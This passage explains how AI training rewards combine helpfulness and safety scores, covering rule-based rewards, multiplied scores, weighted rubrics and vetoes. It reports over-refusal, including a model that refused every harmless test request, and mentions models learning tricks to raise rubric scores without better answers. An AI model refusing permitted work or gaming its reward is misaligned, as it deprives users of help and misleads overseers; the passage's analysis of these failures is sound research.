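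The penalty is zero once the better reply's total score is at least 1 higher than the worse reply's. Because the total includes the helpfulness score, the weights have to be large enough to make up the difference when the worse reply scores higher on helpfulness. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

This changes the result for A and B. Suppose the policy ranks B higher, and a feature that measures medical advice has a value of 0.99 for A and 0 for B. A leads by 1 on helpfulness, so B wins by the required margin if the penalty on that feature is at least 2.02. The equivalent penalty in Sparrow's reward before whitening was 1/23, or 0.043, about 46 times smaller.

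B would not necessarily beat other replies. A third reply that gave medical advice but led B by 3 points on helpfulness would still win with a weight of 2.02. The weights account for such cases only if the fitting data includes them.

OpenAI compared the method with a model trained only to be helpful and one trained on human safety ratings. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which model wrote them:

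| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues report that RBR has the best F1 score, a kind of average that weights the two columns equally. Someone more worried about unsafe content could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings. The set was also fairly small, with 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for a firm refusal.

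The first model trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in the test, which helps explain the middle row. The raters had seen too few refusals of harmless requests for the reward model to learn that these were bad, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training data. OpenAI fixed the data by hand and retrained the model. With RBR, a needless refusal lowers the reward directly, and developers can correct a badly worded proposition without collecting new ratings. The researchers needed only 518 hand-labelled replies, while DeepMind had collected more than 14,000 dialogues.

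The evidence for fitting the weights is weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole, because fitting mostly changed the balance between caution and helpfulness. The researchers also tried hand-set weights, from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for disallowed content, and the same weights multiplied by ten. On a smaller model, replacing the fitted weights with the larger hand-set ones raised the share of safe replies from 94.5% to 98.6% but lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 93.7% to 87.7%. (The paper's table seems to have these two column headings swapped, so these figures follow its text.) The F1 scores were 94.1% for the fitted weights and 92.9% for the larger hand-set ones, with standard errors of almost one point.

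RBR also depends on a capable grader. The largest model classified 93.6% of the propositions correctly, but the next largest classified only 74.8% correctly. The propositions must also be easy to judge, and checking for an apology is much easier than deciding whether a remark is a microaggression.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI later used a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 on safety-related prompts with the reward

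reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. The formula is simple, but the definitions of h and s matter a great deal.

The safety score measures how severe a violation is, whereas Sparrow's rule scores measured only how likely one was. A reply that complies with OpenAI's policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline, minor violation gets something in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative. A dangerous answer (s = 0) and an empty refusal (h = 0) both score zero under the formula, so credit for indirect help lets a good refusal score higher than either.

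The method addresses a problem with training models to decide only whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused to explain how to remotely ignite a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, but gave full instructions when the same request was worded like a technical problem. GPT-5 declined to give the details for the technical version, but pointed to safety standards and offered other help.

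A and B show the difference from Sparrow's reranking formula. If h is the preference factor, A has 0.731 and B has 0.5, so A loses if its safety score is below 0.68. If A's medical advice is treated as a definite violation and scores 0.01, A loses 0.007 to 0.5. A won under Sparrow's formula because the 23rd root turned the same score into 0.82. But if OpenAI's grader scored the advice 0.8, as a minor lapse, A would win here too, by 0.58 to 0.50. That win would depend on how serious the advice was judged to be, whereas A's win in Sparrow comes from the number of rules on the list.

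Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the older refusal training and one with safe completions. Three to five outside reviewers judged each pair of replies to prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%. The share of replies they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

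This is good evidence for the training method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. The safe-completion version also learned from different example answers, which taught it to choose between a full answer, a partial one and a refusal with alternatives. A weighted sum with the same examples and the same definition of helpfulness might have done about as well. The safe-completion version was also slightly less safe on openly malicious requests in the illicit category, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious.

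### Weighted checklists

Many researchers now turn an LLM judge's rubric marks into a training reward. Helpfulness often appears among the criteria, so there may be no separate preference score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the most common formula, a weighted average:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria the reply meets) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A pitfall describes an error to avoid, so a reply gets the 0.9 if it avoids the error.

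The problem is that a reply can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a user asks what to put on a rash, and the rubric has three criteria: naming a treatment (essential, weight 1.0), describing likely causes (important, 0.7) and avoiding personal medical advice (pitfall, 0.9). Reply A meets the first two and scores 1.7 ÷ 2.6, or 0.65. Reply B meets the last two and scores 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or 0.62. Reply A scores higher because naming a treatment has slightly more weight than avoiding the pitfall. Raising the pitfall's weight above 1.0 would reverse the result. Unlike Sparrow's equal average, the formula at least lets a developer make that change.

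Gunjal and colleagues compared this formula with one in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark. The single mark did best overall, and they say fixed weights are easier to interpret but "can be brittle". Training with the single mark improved scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that had no rubric. With a single mark, the outcome for A and B would depend on how much weight the judge gave the pitfall, and a developer couldn't calculate it from a formula.

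They also tried one fixed list of general criteria for every prompt, with equal weights, and it did worse than rubrics written for each question. Sparrow also used a fixed list with equal weights. The comparison is imperfect, since most of Sparrow's rules are prohibitions that apply in any conversation, while these criteria described good answers in general. The comparison is closer for Sparrow's four helpfulness rules, which don't cover what a particular question requires.

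Even equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* notes that a judge may separate good replies from bad ones by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. Suppose a classifier gives 0.95 to replies without threats and 0.05 to threats, but 0.6 to replies without microaggressions and 0.4 to those with one. A threat then lowers the sum by 0.9 and a microaggression by 0.2, although both rules have the same weight and the classifier ranks every reply correctly. Whitening each rule separately would largely remove this difference if violations of both were equally common, because it would divide the narrow-margin rule's scores by a smaller standard deviation.

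### Adding a veto

Several recent designs keep the weighted average for most criteria and let a few cancel it. *CARE* (2026) uses

reward = weighted average × s_1 × s_2 × … × s_k

where s_1 to s_k are the results for k special criteria, each 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. One failure reduces the reward to zero. The special criteria target tricks that a model has learned for raising its score without improving its answers, so that the tricks stop paying. *CARE* reports that similar vetoes have worked in earlier research, including work that Huang and colleagues published in 2025.

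In this formula, if avoiding medical advice is one of the special criteria and the judge recognises the violation, B beats A no matter how much more helpful A is. If the rule is an ordinary criterion, A may win as before, so the result can depend on which rules are chosen as special criteria.

Designs differ in how much credit a violation cancels. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed pitfall removes the credit for a correct final answer and for the other criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents that use software tools, groups criteria into dimensions, and breaking a strict criterion gives only that dimension a penalty score. A reply that breaks one could still outscore another reply by doing well on the other dimensions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests an intermediate design, in which a group of criteria earns credit only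 if the reply meets all of them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* vetoes a reply that clearly fails one essential criterion. It also sets the reward to zero if a reply only partly meets two or more essential criteria, scoring at least 0.5 but less than 1 on each. This second veto needs a judge that gives definite grades. Sparrow's Rule RM is a classifier that outputs probabilities, which would almost never be exactly 1, so nearly every harmless reply would count as partly meeting several rules and get zero reward.

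### When to average and when to veto

A veto is only as good as the classifier behind it. Suppose each rule has its own veto and the classifier wrongly reports a violation in a small share of harmless replies, independently for each rule:

| Rules with a veto | Harmless replies rejected if 2% are wrongly flagged per rule | Harmless replies rejected if 0.2% are wrongly flagged per rule |
|---|---|---|
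| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 23 | 37% | 4.5% |
| 500 | Nearly all | 63% |

If each of 23 rules could veto a reply, and each independently misjudged 2% of harmless replies, training would penalize more than a third of harmless replies, and the agent would probably learn to avoid whole topics. Averaging the rule scores reduces this effect, because one false alarm lowers the average by at most 1/23.

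A threshold with low error rates on a test set can also be wrong about most of the replies it flags elsewhere, because its precision depends on how common unsafe replies are. Meta's threshold had a precision of 89%. If half the replies in the test set were unsafe, the figures imply that the threshold wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. With the same error rates, if only 1% of replies were unsafe, only one flagged reply in 13 would be unsafe.

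However, averaging makes a single violation harder to distinguish from noise, because it shrinks the signal more than the noise. If each of 23 rule scores has an independent random error of about 0.1, the error in their average is only about 0.02. But a clear violation lowers its own score by about 1 and the average by only about 0.04. The violation is therefore about ten times the noise in its own score and only twice the noise in the average. Averaging suits faults that add up, such as repetition, vagueness and straying from the topic, because one of these is a minor flaw but a reply with all of them is poor. It doesn't suit a single threat in an otherwise excellent reply.

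In principle, a weighted sum could handle both cases. If the probabilities were accurate and each weight reflected how much harm a violation does, the developer could subtract the expected harm from the helpfulness score. A serious rule might have a weight of 100 and a minor one 0.1. But with a weight of 100, a drop in the rule score from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the total by a whole point, which equals A's lead over B, and a difference that small may be pure error. With a threshold, that difference has no effect because both scores pass, which is the best argument for using a threshold instead of a very large weight.

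Vetoes also make learning harder at the start. If every reply an agent tries is vetoed, they all get zero reward, and training can't favour the least bad one. Meta's gate avoids this by using the safety score for replies that fail, so a slightly safer reply still gets a higher reward. Reranking needs a similar fallback when all eight candidates fail.

A veto is therefore most defensible for a few severe rules that a classifier can judge reliably, but the severe rules may be the ones with the least data. Sparrow's rule against sexual aggression is an obvious candidate, but DeepMind had recorded only about 37 violations of it. Holding back 30% of those would leave roughly 11 for testing. If the classifier caught nine of the 11, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 98%. DeepMind would have needed more examples before relying on a veto for this rule.

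For the rule against medical advice, by contrast, DeepMind had plenty of recorded violations, but they included debatable cases such as Sparrow's cautious reply about the sore eye. A veto would penalize that reply as heavily as a confident diagnosis. Sparrow's average would also penalize the two equally, but too lightly for the diagnosis. A graded safety score such as OpenAI's could distinguish the two, though DeepMind would have had to ask its raters how serious each violation was.
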